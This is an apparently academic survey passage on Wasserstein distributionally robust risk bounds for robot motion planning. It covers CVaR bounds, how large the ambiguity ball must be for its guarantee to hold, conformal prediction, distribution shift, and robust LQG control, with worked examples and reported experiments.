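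By the duality theorem, no better plan exists. With a penalty of λ = 5 per metre, moving the two closest passes into contact incurs penalties of 0.25 and 0.75. Each collision adds a loss of 1, so the net gains are 0.75 and 0.25. The other passes are too far away for moving them to produce a net gain. The right-hand side of the theorem is therefore 5 × 0.01 + 0.05 × (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.10.

With a radius of 0.02 m, the adversary would have 0.01 m left after moving the first two passes. Moving the third, at 0.30 m, would use 0.015 m, so the adversary could move only two thirds of that sample's weight, and the worst-case probability would be 13.3%.

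Gracia and colleagues use this method to check the nodes of a motion-planning tree. The robot sorts its samples by distance to the nearest obstacle and moves them in that order, which works for obstacles of any shape. To save time, they first merge similar samples. The triangle inequality keeps the result valid if they add the Wasserstein distance between the original and merged samples to the radius. They prefer the method to CVaR partly because the optimisation problems for CVaR grow with the number of samples. But the Lipschitz bound also avoids that problem, since it only requires sorting the losses.

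In the example, the worst-case CVaR reaches its limit of zero at the same radius at which the worst-case collision probability reaches 10%. This is because, as long as no forecast outcome is already a collision, both limits test whether moving the closest 1−α of the probability into contact requires a Wasserstein distance of at least ε. For clearance with p = 1, the CVaR and probability limits then accept exactly the same plans. The severity that CVaR measures only makes a difference once the forecast itself includes a collision. If the closest pass were a 0.25 m overlap, as in an earlier variant of the example, the CVaR limit would fail at any radius, while the probability limit would hold up to ε = 0.0075 m.

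### Robustness as a safety margin

In the Lipschitz bound, the nominal CVaR depends on the plan, but the correction does not if K is the same for every plan. The effect on planning depends on whether the planner uses CVaR as an objective or a constraint.

When a planner minimises the bound, the correction adds the same constant to every plan's score. The planner therefore picks the same plan as it would by minimising the nominal CVaR, whatever the radius. It reports a higher risk but lacks protection from the optimizer's curse, and that protection was one of the main reasons to want robustness.

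In a constraint, the correction changes behaviour only as a wider safety margin would. Beklaryan and colleagues state that adding ε/(1−α)^(1/p) to the CVaR of a clearance loss is the same as adding it to the required clearance. In the running example, a robot that plans with a ball of radius 0.01 m behaves exactly like one that ignores distributional robustness and keeps its average clearance in the tail at or above 0.10 m.

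An engineer could have set that margin by hand. The theory provides a way to derive it from data, but only if the radius itself comes from data. The formula can also be used to check whether a proposed radius is reasonable. In their ground-vehicle simulation, Beklaryan and colleagues use ε = 0.094 m at α = 0.95, which gives a margin of 1.88 m around each vehicle, more than twice the vehicle's length of 0.8 m.

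Their method allows a separate radius, and so a separate margin, for each obstacle and each prediction step. A robot could then keep further from an erratic cyclist than from a parked van, and further from where the cyclist may be in a second than from where the cyclist is now. These different margins can change which plan is best, even when the planner uses them in an objective.

### When the bound is loose

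The bound is exact when the adversary can raise the loss at the full rate K by moving outcomes in the tail, and can move them far enough to use the whole radius of the ball. Both conditions hold for every p if an obstacle is free to move straight towards the robot.

Physical limits can take that room away. Suppose a kerb keeps the obstacle at least 0.05 m from the robot's path. With ε = 0.01 m, the adversary can bring the second-closest pass up to the kerb but no further, so the worst-case CVaR is −0.05 m, not the zero given by the quick formula. With ε = 0.02 m, the formula's bound rises to +0.10 m, and the robot rejects a plan under which a collision is impossible. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's convex program can account for the kerb because it takes the set of possible outcomes as an input, which the quick formula ignores.

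The bound can also exceed the largest overlap that is physically possible. At α = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 m, the bound for the running example is 0.95 m, but two round robots, each with a radius of 0.25 m, cannot overlap by more than 0.50 m. This error is harmless if the safety limit is zero, because the plan fails with or without it.

For other losses, the bound may not exist. The slope of Hakobyan and Yang's squared-distance loss is twice the distance, so it has no upper limit and no single K works everywhere. They instead bound the worst-case CVaR with a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknowns include matrices that must have no negative eigenvalues.

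Losses that grow faster than the transport cost cause a worse problem, because they can make the worst case infinite. Suppose the uncertain quantity is an obstacle's speed and the loss is the impact energy, which grows with the square of the speed. With p = 1, the adversary can increase the speed by v with probability ε/v. The transport cost is ε for every v, but the contribution to the expected loss grows in proportion to v. The worst case is therefore infinite for any positive radius, unless the engineer sets a maximum speed. Gao and Kleywegt avoid this by choosing p at least as large as the growth rate of the loss, so p = 2 is enough here.

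### When robustness changes the decision

Robustness affects the choice of plan when some plans are more sensitive to model errors than others. Suppose the delay before a robot's brakes respond is uncertain. The loss is the distance the robot travels during the delay minus the gap in front of it, so K is the robot's speed and the ball's radius ε is in seconds. With α = 0.90, p = 1 and ε = 0.01 s, the correction is 0.1 s times the speed.

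| Plan | Speed | Nominal CVaR | Correction | Worst-case CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, with a large gap | 3 m/s | −0.25 m | 0.30 m | +0.05 m |
| Slow, with a smaller gap | 1 m/s | −0.15 m | 0.10 m | −0.05 m |

The fast plan has a lower nominal CVaR than the slow plan but a higher worst-case CVaR. A fixed safety margin could not have reversed the ranking, because it would have raised both plans' values equally.

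The general form of this effect is called regularisation. Suppose the loss is a·x, where x is the decision and a is a vector of uncertain coefficients. Gao and Kleywegt show that with p = 1 the worst-case expected loss is then

nominal expected loss + ε‖x‖*

where ‖x‖* is the dual norm, the largest value of a·x over all vectors a of length 1. If d is the ordinary Euclidean distance, this is just the length of x. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn cite a similar result for a broad class of risk measures when there is no restriction on the possible outcomes. For CVaR the penalty is ε‖x‖*/(1−α)^(1/p). Statisticians have long added penalties of this kind to stop a model from fitting the noise in its data, and here the penalty does provide protection from the optimizer's curse, because it counts against decisions that rely heavily on uncertain coefficients.

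For a robot planner, the effect of robustness depends on how the loss responds to the uncertain quantity. If an obstacle's position is uncertain and the loss is clearance, every plan has the same K, so robustness adds the same margin to each. If the robot's own dynamics are uncertain, for example because of a delay, a friction coefficient or an unknown payload, K usually depends on speed and acceleration, so robustness favours gentler plans.

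### What the distance guards against

All of these results depend on d, the distance between two outcomes. Zhu and colleagues describe it as a way to encode knowledge of the task. A manipulation task might use a distance based on the arm's kinematics, and a navigation task might use the length of the shortest route. The choice of d also determines which errors the adversary can introduce most easily, and so which ones the robot guards against. Total variation is a Wasserstein distance with p = 1 and d equal to 1 between any two different outcomes, so it treats a near miss and a head-on crash as equally close to the forecast.

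Ordinary distance in metres weights every direction equally, but a predictor may be good at telling which lane a car will be in and poor at telling when it will arrive. An engineer can reflect this by counting each metre of movement across the lane as five metres and leaving movement along the lane unchanged. In the running example, if the clearance is across the lane, K falls from 1 to 0.2 and the correction from 0.10 to 0.02 m. The robot passes closer to the side of the car and keeps the full margin in front of and behind it, but it loses most of its protection against a lane change that the predictor misses.

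An obstacle can also turn, so the distance must put metres and degrees on a common scale. Beklaryan and colleagues multiply the obstacle's rotation by its radius and add the result to the shift in its position. They prove that K is still 1 under this distance. For a car with a radius of 2 m, a heading error of 10 degrees counts as much as a shift of 0.35 m, which is about how far its corners would move.

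Blanchet and Murthy's version of duality allows infinite transport costs, which an engineer could use to rule out moves that take a pedestrian through a wall. With several budgets, as in *Path-Space Model Risk*, the engineer could also limit timing errors and position errors separately, so that the adversary could not make one larger by making the other smaller.

If the distance compares only the positions of known obstacles, the ball leaves out the possibility that the robot has failed to detect one. For example, a ball around the forecast for two cyclists contains only distributions for two cyclists. Gao and Kleywegt address a similar problem in modelling arrivals at a sensor, where both the times and the number of arrivals are uncertain. One distance they suggest adds up the differences in arrival times, plus 1 for each missing or extra arrival. A planner could compare lists of obstacles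 in the same way. If an extra obstacle counted as much as moving a known one by a metre, a ball of radius 0.01 m would include distributions with a 1% chance that the robot had overlooked an obstacle.

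## How large the ball must be for the guarantee to hold

A planner can compute the worst-case CVaR for any radius, but the result bounds the real risk only if the ball contains the true distribution. Suppose an engineer centres the ball on N samples and makes ε large enough that

P(Wasserstein distance from the samples to the true distribution ≤ ε) ≥ 1−β

where the probability is over the random draw of the samples. Then, with data confidence 1−β,

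true CVaR ≤ worst-case CVaR over the ball, for every plan at once

If the true distribution is in the ball, the worst case covers it, so the bound holds for every plan at once. It needs to hold for every plan because the planner picks one after seeing the data. The planner can search thousands of trajectories and the bound still holds for the one it chooses, even if robustness did not change the choice. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call such a bound a certificate and use "reliability" for the probability that it holds.

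The two confidence levels limit different risks. With α = 0.95, β = 0.001 and a worst-case CVaR of at most zero, at most one dataset in a thousand gives a ball that excludes the true distribution. With any other dataset, the probability of a collision is at most 5%. If a robot built a new ball from fresh data every second, an average of 3.6 balls an hour could exclude the true distribution without exceeding β.

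### What the guarantee assumes

The samples must be independent and come from the distribution the robot meets in use. Frames from the same video are not independent, so 500 frames of one pedestrian crossing a road are closer to one sample than to 500. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) extends its results on the average distance to some dependent data, such as Markov chains, but leaves the matching high-probability bounds to later work.

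The distribution also needs bounded support or light tails for the radius to stay small at high confidence. The radius then grows only slowly as β shrinks. Fournier and Guillin also cover heavier tails, for which the radius grows faster. If the probability of exceeding ℓ falls as 1/ℓ³, each tenfold cut in β roughly doubles the part of the radius that comes from the tail.

Finally, the engineer must know certain constants, such as the diameter of the support. Data cannot establish a hard limit of this kind, because a future cyclist may ride faster than any in the recordings.

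### How fast the ball can shrink

For p = 1 and a distribution without heavy tails, Fournier and Guillin show that the average distance between N samples and the truth shrinks at least as fast as

- N^(−1/2) in one dimension
- N^(−1/2) log N in two dimensions
- N^(−1/d) in d dimensions, for d above 2

Halving the distance therefore takes eight times as much data in three dimensions and 64 times as much in six.

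The last rate cannot be improved in general, as a uniform distribution on a cube shows. If we divide the cube into N equal cells and draw N points at random, about 37% of the cells stay empty, however large N is. The probability that belongs in those cells has to be moved from samples outside them, typically over a distance comparable to the width of a cell, which is proportional to N^(−1/d).

Gracia and colleagues write the rate as N^(−n) for n dimensions, but the theorem they cite gives N^(−1/n). Under the printed rate, a distribution would become easier to learn as the number of dimensions grows.

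If the ball covers whole trajectories, a forecast of an obstacle's position on a plane over 15 time steps has 30 dimensions, and halving the radius would take about a billion times as much data. Using a separate two-dimensional ball for each step needs far less data, and the engineer only has to divide β among the 15 balls. However, separate balls support a limit at each step, not directly on the CVaR of the whole run, which depends on how errors at different steps are related.

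### A radius in metres

Gracia and colleagues compute the radius for p = 1 as

ε = g + φ√(ln(1/β)/(2N))

Here g is an upper bound on the average distance between the samples and the true distribution, and φ is the diameter of the support. The second term allows for an unlucky dataset. Replacing one sample moves a share 1/N of the probability by at most φ, so this changes the distance by at most φ/N. McDiarmid's inequality uses this bound to limit how far the distance is likely to rise above its average.

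With φ = 2 m, β = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the second term alone is 0.118 m. At α = 0.95, the Lipschitz bound from the previous section multiplies it by 20, which adds 2.35 m to the required clearance. A robot that ignored the probabilities and assumed the worst position the obstacle could take would need to add at most 2 m, the width of the support. Getting the term's contribution to the clearance below 0.1 m takes about 553,000 samples.

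The other term, g, is larger. Fournier and Guillin left its constants unspecified, but *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) later gave explicit values. The table uses these values for a support that fits in a cube with a diagonal of 2 m, again with β = 0.001 and α = 0.95.

| Dimensions | g at N = 1,000 | Radius ε at N = 1,000 | Added clearance | Samples for 0.1 m of added clearance |
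|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 m | 0.27 m | 5.4 m | 2.9 million |
| 2 | 0.38 m | 0.50 m | 10.0 m | 39 million |
| 3 | 0.74 m | 0.86 m | 17.2 m | 3.4 billion |
| 4 | 0.87 m | 0.99 m | 19.8 m | 930 billion |

Better constants would lower these figures but would not change the rate at which they grow with dimension.

Switching to p = 2 cuts the multiplier from 20 to about 4.5, but the ball has to be larger. In two dimensions with 1,000 samples, using Fournier's bound on the average distance adds 2.3 m of clearance for p = 2 and 7.6 m for p = 1. With enough data, p = 1 needs less clearance than p = 2, because the bound for p = 2 shrinks only as N^(−1/4). Reducing this added clearance to 0.1 m takes about 260 million samples for p = 2 and 29 million for p = 1.

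### A planner with a computed radius

Gracia and colleagues (2026) built a motion planner that uses a radius of this kind. Their robot has linear dynamics, or dynamics that a controller can make linear, and is subject to a disturbance with known support but unknown distribution. Feedback keeps the robot near a reference trajectory. The random tracking error evolves independently of the reference, so engineers can learn the error's distribution once, before planning. The planner then shifts the same balls along each candidate path.

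They call the sequence of balls an ambiguity tube. They compute balls from data at only 20 time steps, each with a twentieth of the permitted β, and derive the rest from the dynamics. Because the feedback is stable, the error's distribution converges, so a ball learned at a late step needs little enlargement to cover all later steps. The tube can therefore extend indefinitely, and its data confidence does not fall as the mission gets longer. The limit on collision probability still applies to each step separately.

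The method keeps the balls small by learning only the quantities that the constraints involve. Obstacles constrain the robot's position, so a two-dimensional tube is enough for them even if the full state has four or eight dimensions. A limit on control effort has a separate tube. With 10⁸ samples and the 2 m diameter used above, the formula gives a radius of 3 mm in two dimensions and 49 mm in four.

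The experiments used 10⁸ simulated trajectories, β = 0.001 and a collision limit that was apparently 1% per step (the paper prints 0.01 as the required probability of safety). In the main test, a robot with a four-dimensional state had to get through a gap. Gracia and colleagues compared their planner with two that use moment sets, over 100 runs with a limit of 300 seconds each. The two moment-based planners had the same success rates in these gaps.

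| Noise | Width of gap | Moment-based planners | Wasserstein planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian | 0.3 | 0% | 100% |
| Gaussian | 0.18 | 0% | 97% |
| Non-Gaussian | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Non-Gaussian | 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Non-Gaussian | 0.3 | 0% | 33% |

The 33% seems to be due more to the time limit than to the size of the ball. The planner first tries a quick, cautious check, and when that fails, it only sometimes runs the exact calculation of the worst-case collision probability. A version that always ran the exact calculation got through the same gap in 71% of runs. The Wasserstein planner loses its advantage in open spaces, where the moment-based planners succeeded almost every time and the simpler one took about 0.01 seconds, compared with several seconds for the Wasserstein planner. A drone with an eight-dimensional state reached its goal in every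 run of three further scenes, in 4 to 10 seconds on average. When the researchers simulated the plans from the main test, 99–100% of the trajectories succeeded.

This is good evidence that a computed radius need not stop a robot from acting, but only with a very large amount of data. A physical robot that completed one trajectory a second would need more than three years to record 10⁸ trajectories. A simulator can produce that many easily, but the guarantee then covers the simulator's noise. It covers the real robot's noise only if the two have the same distribution.

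According to the same paper, every earlier sampling-based planner with Wasserstein sets that its authors know of treated the radius as a tuning parameter. The amount of data and computing needed probably explains this. Long and colleagues describe the same practice more widely and attribute it to constants that are too conservative and can rarely be computed. A plan made with a tuned radius is still safe against every distribution in the ball, but there is no guarantee that the ball contains the true distribution.

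### A smaller ball can be enough

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) points out that a ball containing the true distribution is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. The smallest radius that preserves the guarantee often shrinks much faster than N^(−1/d).

The case of a single plan, fixed before anyone looks at the data, shows how this can happen. Its loss is one number, whatever the dimension of the obstacle's motion. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with data confidence 1−β, the true probability of exceeding any loss level is at most the sampled share plus √(ln(1/β)/(2N)). In the minimisation formula for CVaR, the expected excess over z is the area under these exceedance probabilities beyond z. If the loss has a range of at most φ, the area grows by at most φ times that correction, so

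true CVaR ≤ sampled CVaR + φ√(ln(1/β)/(2N))/(1−α)

This is the earlier margin without g. In the example it is 2.35 m for 1,000 samples and 0.1 m for 553,000, in any number of dimensions. For 1,000 samples, a ball with a radius of 0.118 m gives the same bound through the Lipschitz formula, but it may well not contain the true distribution. If that distribution is uniform on a six-dimensional cube with a 2 m diagonal, a random point is on average about 0.18 m from the nearest sample, so the ball is typically too small to contain the distribution.

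However, a planner chooses its plan after seeing the data. If it chooses among 1,200 candidates fixed before the data arrived, dividing β among them raises the radius from 0.118 to 0.167 m, a modest increase. For a continuous family of plans, the increase depends on how much the losses of different plans can vary. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) gives guarantees for general losses that avoid the dimension-dependent rate. In that analysis, a well-chosen radius balances the average loss on the data against how steeply the loss varies. Long and colleagues cite this work and related work by Blanchet and colleagues as ways to set the radius, but warn that the resulting bounds may still depend on unknown constants and can be very conservative with few samples.

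Even the fixed-plan margin is far larger than the typical error in the CVaR estimate. If the loss is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25 m, cut off at four standard deviations on each side, its range is 2 m. With 1,000 samples, the standard error of the CVaR estimate at α = 0.95 is about 0.02 m, less than a hundredth of the certified margin.

Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a certificate must also cover distributions with a rare disaster that the data miss. An outcome with a probability of 0.69% has a one in a thousand chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. If it is 2 m worse than everything else, it adds 0.0069 × 2/0.05, or about 0.28 m, to the CVaR. If all the samples show the same loss, any method that assumes only the 2 m range must therefore allow for at least this much, and would need about 2,800 samples to reduce the allowance to 0.1 m. The number of samples needed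 for one fixed plan therefore lies somewhere between 2,800 and 553,000, depending on the data and the method.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids the dimension problem by reducing each forecast error to one number, called a score. For an obstacle, the score can be the distance between its predicted and actual positions. The method uses N recorded scores to find a threshold that the next score will fall below with probability at least α. A robot that stays at least this far from the predicted position meets a chance constraint whichever plan it chooses, because the score does not depend on the plan.

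The α-quantile of the recorded scores is too low a threshold for about half of all datasets. Conformal prediction corrects this by using a higher quantile. With 1,000 scores, α = 0.90 and β = 0.10, it uses the 913th smallest score instead of the 900th. The number of scores below the true quantile follows a binomial distribution, so this correction is exact and works for any continuous distribution. A correction based on a Wasserstein ball around the scores keeps the original quantile and adds a radius to it.

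The largest of N scores falls below the true quantile with probability α^N, so the method needs enough scores that α^N ≤ β. At β = 0.05, this means at least 59 scores for α = 0.95 and 299 for α = 0.99. Versions based on looser inequalities need more, up to 639 and 15,178 respectively. These sample sizes only ensure that the threshold is finite, and it may still be very large.

The added radius is finite for any N, but certifying it takes stronger assumptions. Long and colleagues use p = ∞, for which the radius is

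ε = (1/m)√(ln(2/β)/(2N))

where m is the lowest probability density anywhere on the support. For a score spread uniformly over 2 m, with N = 1,000 and β = 0.001, this gives 0.12 m. With p = ∞ the Lipschitz bound does not multiply the radius, so it adds only 0.12 m to the CVaR too. But the assumption is doing the work, since it rules out rare outcomes. For the truncated Gaussian above, whose density is tiny at the edges, the same formula gives 115 m. The conformal correction depends on the density near the target quantile alone, and Long and colleagues prove that it is asymptotically smaller than the certified radius.

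They tested both corrections on 49,787 vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, a driving dataset. They predicted each trajectory by assuming that the vehicle would hold its speed and heading for 6 seconds. In each of 1,000 trials, they set a threshold from 1,000 trajectories, with α = 0.90 and β = 0.10, and checked it on the others.

| Correction | Average threshold | Trials in which at least 90% of the other scores fell below it |
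|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal, valid only on average over datasets | 24.0 m | 55% |
| Exact conformal | 24.8 m | 89% |
| Conformal with a looser inequality | 26.8 m | 100% |
| Added radius of 1 m | 24.9 m | 93% |
| Added radius of 3 m | 26.9 m | 100% |

The 89% is within measurement error of the 90% target. A radius of 1 m did about as well as the exact conformal correction, but it was chosen rather than certified, so only the test on held-out trajectories showed that it was large enough. No default radius would suit both this task and a multiple-choice test for language models, where scores lie between 0 and 1 and the tested radii were 0.002 and 0.003. At 0.003, the method failed to rule out any of the four answers in 16% of trials.

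Neither correction makes up for a poor predictor, because few roads have room for a car to stay 24 m from the predicted position of every other vehicle.

The same reduction to a score can also bound CVaR, which ordinary conformal prediction does not. If an obstacle is R metres from its predicted position, the clearance differs from its predicted value by at most R. A plan's CVaR is therefore at most its loss at the predicted position plus the CVaR of R, by monotonicity and translation invariance. This means that one bound on the CVaR of R, from the fixed-plan formula, covers every plan without the dimension-dependent term. The resulting bound is conservative because it treats a prediction error away from the robot's path as if it were towards it.

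### When the data come from somewhere else

Both methods need extra protection against distribution shift. If a ball of radius ε around the samples contains the old distribution, and the new distribution is within a Wasserstein distance η of the old one, then a ball of radius ε + η around the samples contains the new distribution, by the triangle inequality. The Lipschitz bound multiplies ε and η by the same factor, which is 20 for p = 1 and α = 0.95.

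Long and colleagues show that, for thresholds on a score, a shift of at most η in the Wasserstein distance with p = ∞ adds η to both the conformal threshold and the distributionally robust one. They also consider shifts in which a small share of the probability can move any distance, for example because a few drivers behave in a completely new way. Increasing the quantile level by that share accounts for this part of the shift.

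In one test they set the thresholds on vehicles driving straight and applied them to turning vehicles, which raised the 90th percentile of the prediction error from 20.2 to 29.7 m.

| Correction | Allowance for shift | Average threshold | Turning vehicles below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | none | 20.3 m | 67% |
| Conformal | 8 m | 31.1 m | 92% |
| Distributionally robust | 8 m | 31.5 m | 92% |
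| Conformal | 5 m, plus 5% of vehicles by any distance | 36.7 m | 97% |
| Distributionally robust | 5 m, plus 5% of vehicles by any distance | 33.1 m | 94% |

Both methods work if the allowance is the right size, but that size is hard to know. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore hardly changed the errors, so an engineer who expected geography to matter more than turning would have protected the robot against the wrong shift. In another test, with corrupted photographs, the researchers chose one of the allowances so that a conformal method would reach its target at the mildest level of corruption. Every method fell short as the corruption got worse, because the allowance stayed the same while the shift grew.

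## Ambiguity sets around learned models

The guarantees in the previous section require samples from the true distribution. A robot with a learned forecaster often draws its samples from the forecast instead, so the radius has to cover both the error from finite sampling and the error in the forecast itself.

### Sampling error and model error

Suppose a forecaster predicts that an obstacle will pass at a mean clearance of 0.60 m, while the true mean is 0.30 m. The robot draws N samples from the forecaster and centres the ball on them. By the triangle inequality,

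distance from samples to truth ≤ distance from samples to forecast + distance from forecast to truth

The first term on the right is sampling error, which the robot can make arbitrarily small by drawing more samples. The second is model error, which does not depend on the number of samples. Here it is at least 0.30 m, because a Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference between the means.

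As with Gracia and colleagues' simulated trajectories, a finite-sample guarantee computed from these draws covers only the distribution that produced them.

### Data collected under another policy

Real observations can also mislead, because a robot's policy affects which situations it meets. Suppose a learned model predicts the robot's next position with an error of 2 cm at low speed and 20 cm at high speed. The policy that collected the data drove fast in 2% of steps, so a threshold set at the 95th percentile of the recorded errors is 2 cm. A planner then uses the model to find quicker routes and drives fast half the time. Half of the model's errors now exceed the threshold, and collecting more data with the first policy would leave it at 2 cm.

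For p = 1, the two error distributions are 0.48 × 0.18 = 0.086 m apart, and an engineer who knew this distance could add it to the radius. But the distance depends on the new policy, which depends on the radius, since a larger radius can make the robot drive more gently. The optimizer's curse makes the shift worse because the planner favors actions for which the model's predictions are too optimistic. Successive states in a run are also far from independent.

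*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a robot that plans from camera images. One network compresses each image into a short vector, and another predicts how the vector will change after each action. Conformal prediction gives a set of likely prediction errors, and the planner must stay inside an ellipsoid that contains most of the calibration data. This keeps the robot out of unfamiliar states, but the robot could still spend most of its time in the part of the ellipsoid where the model is worst. The guarantee therefore assumes that errors in use are exchangeable with the calibration errors. Nath and colleagues vary the starting states and goals when they collect the calibration data to make this assumption more plausible.

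### A ball around a Gaussian process forecast

Hakobyan and Yang (2020), in *Learning-Based Distributionally Robust Motion Control with Gaussian Processes*, put a Wasserstein ball around a learned forecast of an obstacle's motion. Their controller repeats five steps:

1. It records the obstacle's last 20 positions, headings and velocities.
2. A Gaussian process fitted to these records predicts the obstacle's velocity. Adding up the predicted velocities, with a linear approximation at each step, gives a Gaussian distribution for its position and heading at each of the next five time steps.
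3. The controller draws 50 samples from each Gaussian and converts each sample into the four lines along the sides of a rectangular obstacle.
4. It puts a ball with p = 1 around the samples and looks for the cheapest plan whose worst-case CVaR is at most 0.01 at every step, with α = 0.95. The loss is how far the robot is inside the obstacle, or zero if it is outside.
5. It applies the first action and starts again.

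Duality makes the problem in step 4 finite but not convex, so the solver finds only a local optimum. Because the samples come from the Gaussian process itself, drawing more than 50 would reduce only the sampling error.

In simulation, a car followed the centreline of a track past two moving obstacles. When one obstacle suddenly changed heading, the controller without an ambiguity ball crashed. The robust controller finished the lap at all three radii tested, from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. Its driving cost was 43% higher at the largest radius than at the smallest. Computing each plan took almost 0.7 seconds, about 70 times the car's control interval of 0.01 seconds.

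The radii look tiny because they measure changes in the coefficients of the lines in step 3, not distances in metres. A small change in a line's direction shifts it more at points farther from the map's origin. By the Lipschitz bound, a radius of 5 × 10⁻⁵ adds at most 1 mm to the worst-case CVaR if the robot is at the origin, and at most 10 cm if it is 100 m away. The amount of protection therefore depends on where the engineer puts the origin.

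### The risk map

In their later work on risk maps, Hakobyan and Yang centre the ball directly on the Gaussian, with p = 2. This removes the sampling error, so the whole radius is left for model error. The map gives a risk for each position the robot could occupy at each future step. The risk is the worst-case CVaR of the squared safe distance minus the squared distance to the obstacle, or zero if that is negative.

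A semidefinite program computes an upper bound on this CVaR from the Gaussian's mean and covariance. It uses the fact that any distribution in the ball must have a similar mean and covariance. In one dimension, the condition is

(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² ≤ ε²

The program finds the largest CVaR among all distributions that meet this condition. These include every distribution in the ball, so the bound is safe, but also many outside it. At radius zero the ball contains only the Gaussian, but the program still maximises over every distribution with the same mean and covariance. For a linear loss at α = 0.95, this raises the margin from 2.06 to 4.36 standard deviations, so part of the method's conservatism does not come from the radius.

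Hakobyan and Yang tested a car on a highway and a service robot among three moving obstacles. The car used the map to check the branches of a motion-planning tree, and the robot used MPC. The costs of the two tests are not comparable.

| Test | Radius (m) | Collision rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.0001 | 5.2% | 3,223 |
| Highway | 0.01 | 3.4% | 3,224 |
| Highway | 0.05 | 2.8% | 3,303 |
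| Highway | 0.1 | 2.4% | 3,796 |
| Service robot | no ball, 100 samples | 5.6% | 3.7 |
| Service robot | 0.00001 | 3.4% | 5.7 |
| Service robot | 0.0001 | 0.5% | 18.4 |
| Service robot | 0.01 | 0.1% | 30.7 |

The smallest radius for the service robot is a hundredth of a millimetre, which is too small to explain the drop from 5.6% to 3.4%. The semidefinite program's extra conservatism is a more likely cause. Solving the programs during control would take too long, so the robot used a neural network to approximate the map. In a separate accuracy test, the network's average error was 0.0003 to 0.0004 m², about as large as the robot's risk tolerance of 0.0004 m². Because each radius needs its own trained network, some of the differences between the small radii may come from the networks. In another check, the network misclassified unsafe situations as safe at rates of 0.08% to 0.4%, so the upper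 bound is no longer guaranteed.

Each collision rate comes from repeating one scripted scene with random errors added to the forecasts. In the highway test, these errors had a standard deviation of about 3 cm. The rates do not predict how often the robots would collide in new scenes.

Hakobyan and Yang chose the radii by hand, and nothing guarantees that the balls contain the true distribution. A car that turns 30 degrees away from its predicted heading at 5 m/s is 2.6 m from its predicted position after one second, the length of the highway planner's horizon. A ball of radius 0.1 m around the forecast cannot contain a distribution that puts all its probability on that outcome. If the robot still avoids the car, much of the reason is that it replans every 0.1 seconds.

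### How dynamics change the radius

A new disturbance affects the robot's own motion at each step, and the planner needs a ball for the state many steps later. Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Uncertainty Propagation via Optimal Transport*, warn against moving the centre of the ball through the dynamics while keeping the radius the same. The radius must double if the dynamics double every distance, and it should shrink to zero if they send every state to the same point.

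In several dimensions, a linear map can stretch one direction and shrink another. Multiplying the radius by the largest stretch is safe but can be far too cautious. Aolaritei and colleagues keep the radius and change the distance. They measure a move after the map by the smallest move before the map that would have the same effect. The resulting set is exact if the map can reach every point of the new space, and otherwise it contains the exact set. For nonlinear maps, their result is exact if each new state comes from exactly one old state.

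A one-dimensional example shows how ambiguity builds up over time:

next state = a × state + action + disturbance

If the distribution of each disturbance is within 0.01 m of the predicted one, the distribution of the state after T steps is within 0.01 × (1 + a + … + a^(T−1)) m of its prediction. The distance equals this bound if every disturbance is 0.01 m larger than predicted. The table gives the bound for T = 20 and the clearance that the Lipschitz bound adds at α = 0.95 and p = 2.

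| Value of a | Radius after 20 steps | Added clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (unstable) | 0.57 m | 2.56 m |
| 1.0 | 0.20 m | 0.89 m |
| 0.5 | 0.02 m | 0.09 m |

Feedback can move a robot from the first row to the last. If the action is −0.6 × state + v, then a falls from 1.1 to 0.5. The planned part v moves the centre of the ball but does not change its size. Aolaritei, Lanzetti and Dörfler (2023), in *Capture, Propagate, and Control Distributional Uncertainty*, show that feedback and planned actions have the same separate effects in linear systems of any dimension. An engineer can therefore choose the feedback to shrink the ball and the planned actions to move its centre, as long as the motors are strong enough for both. Gracia and colleagues' ambiguity tube depends on the same contraction.

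The method in the 2023 paper also reduces the data needed. If the disturbances are independent and have the same distribution at every step, a ball for one disturbance extends to a sequence of T disturbances with a radius √T times as large for p = 2. The engineer can then learn the distribution of a single disturbance, in two or three dimensions, instead of a distribution over whole trajectories. The independence assumption fails if, for example, a steady wind blows throughout a run.

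*Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) approximates the distribution of a nonlinear system's state by a finite set of points and bounds the error. The method can make the error from this approximation arbitrarily small, and the paper tests it on systems with up to ten dimensions.

### When robustness leaves the controller unchanged

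Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control is the textbook problem with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, and Gaussian noise in both the motion and the sensors. In the best controller, a Kalman filter estimates the state by weighing the model's prediction against the sensor readings, and a fixed linear rule turns the estimate into an action.

*Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues, 2023) replaces each Gaussian with a Wasserstein ball around it and minimises the worst-case expected cost over a finite horizon. It proves that a linear policy is still optimal, even though the adversary may choose non-Gaussian noise. The paper's algorithm searches for the worst noise distributions and then designs a Kalman filter for them. *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Gaussian Regulator with Stationary Distributions* (2024) gives a similar result, in which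 the worst noise is Gaussian and the controller keeps its two standard parts. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to other ambiguity sets, including those based on KL divergence, and shows that the worst-case noise has zero mean.

In one dimension, if the predicted noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the radius is 0.05 with p = 2, the worst-case noise has a standard deviation of 0.15. The rule that turns estimates into actions does not depend on the size of the noise, so robustness changes only how much weight the filter gives the sensors relative to the model. If the robot can measure its state exactly, this kind of robustness does not change its behaviour.

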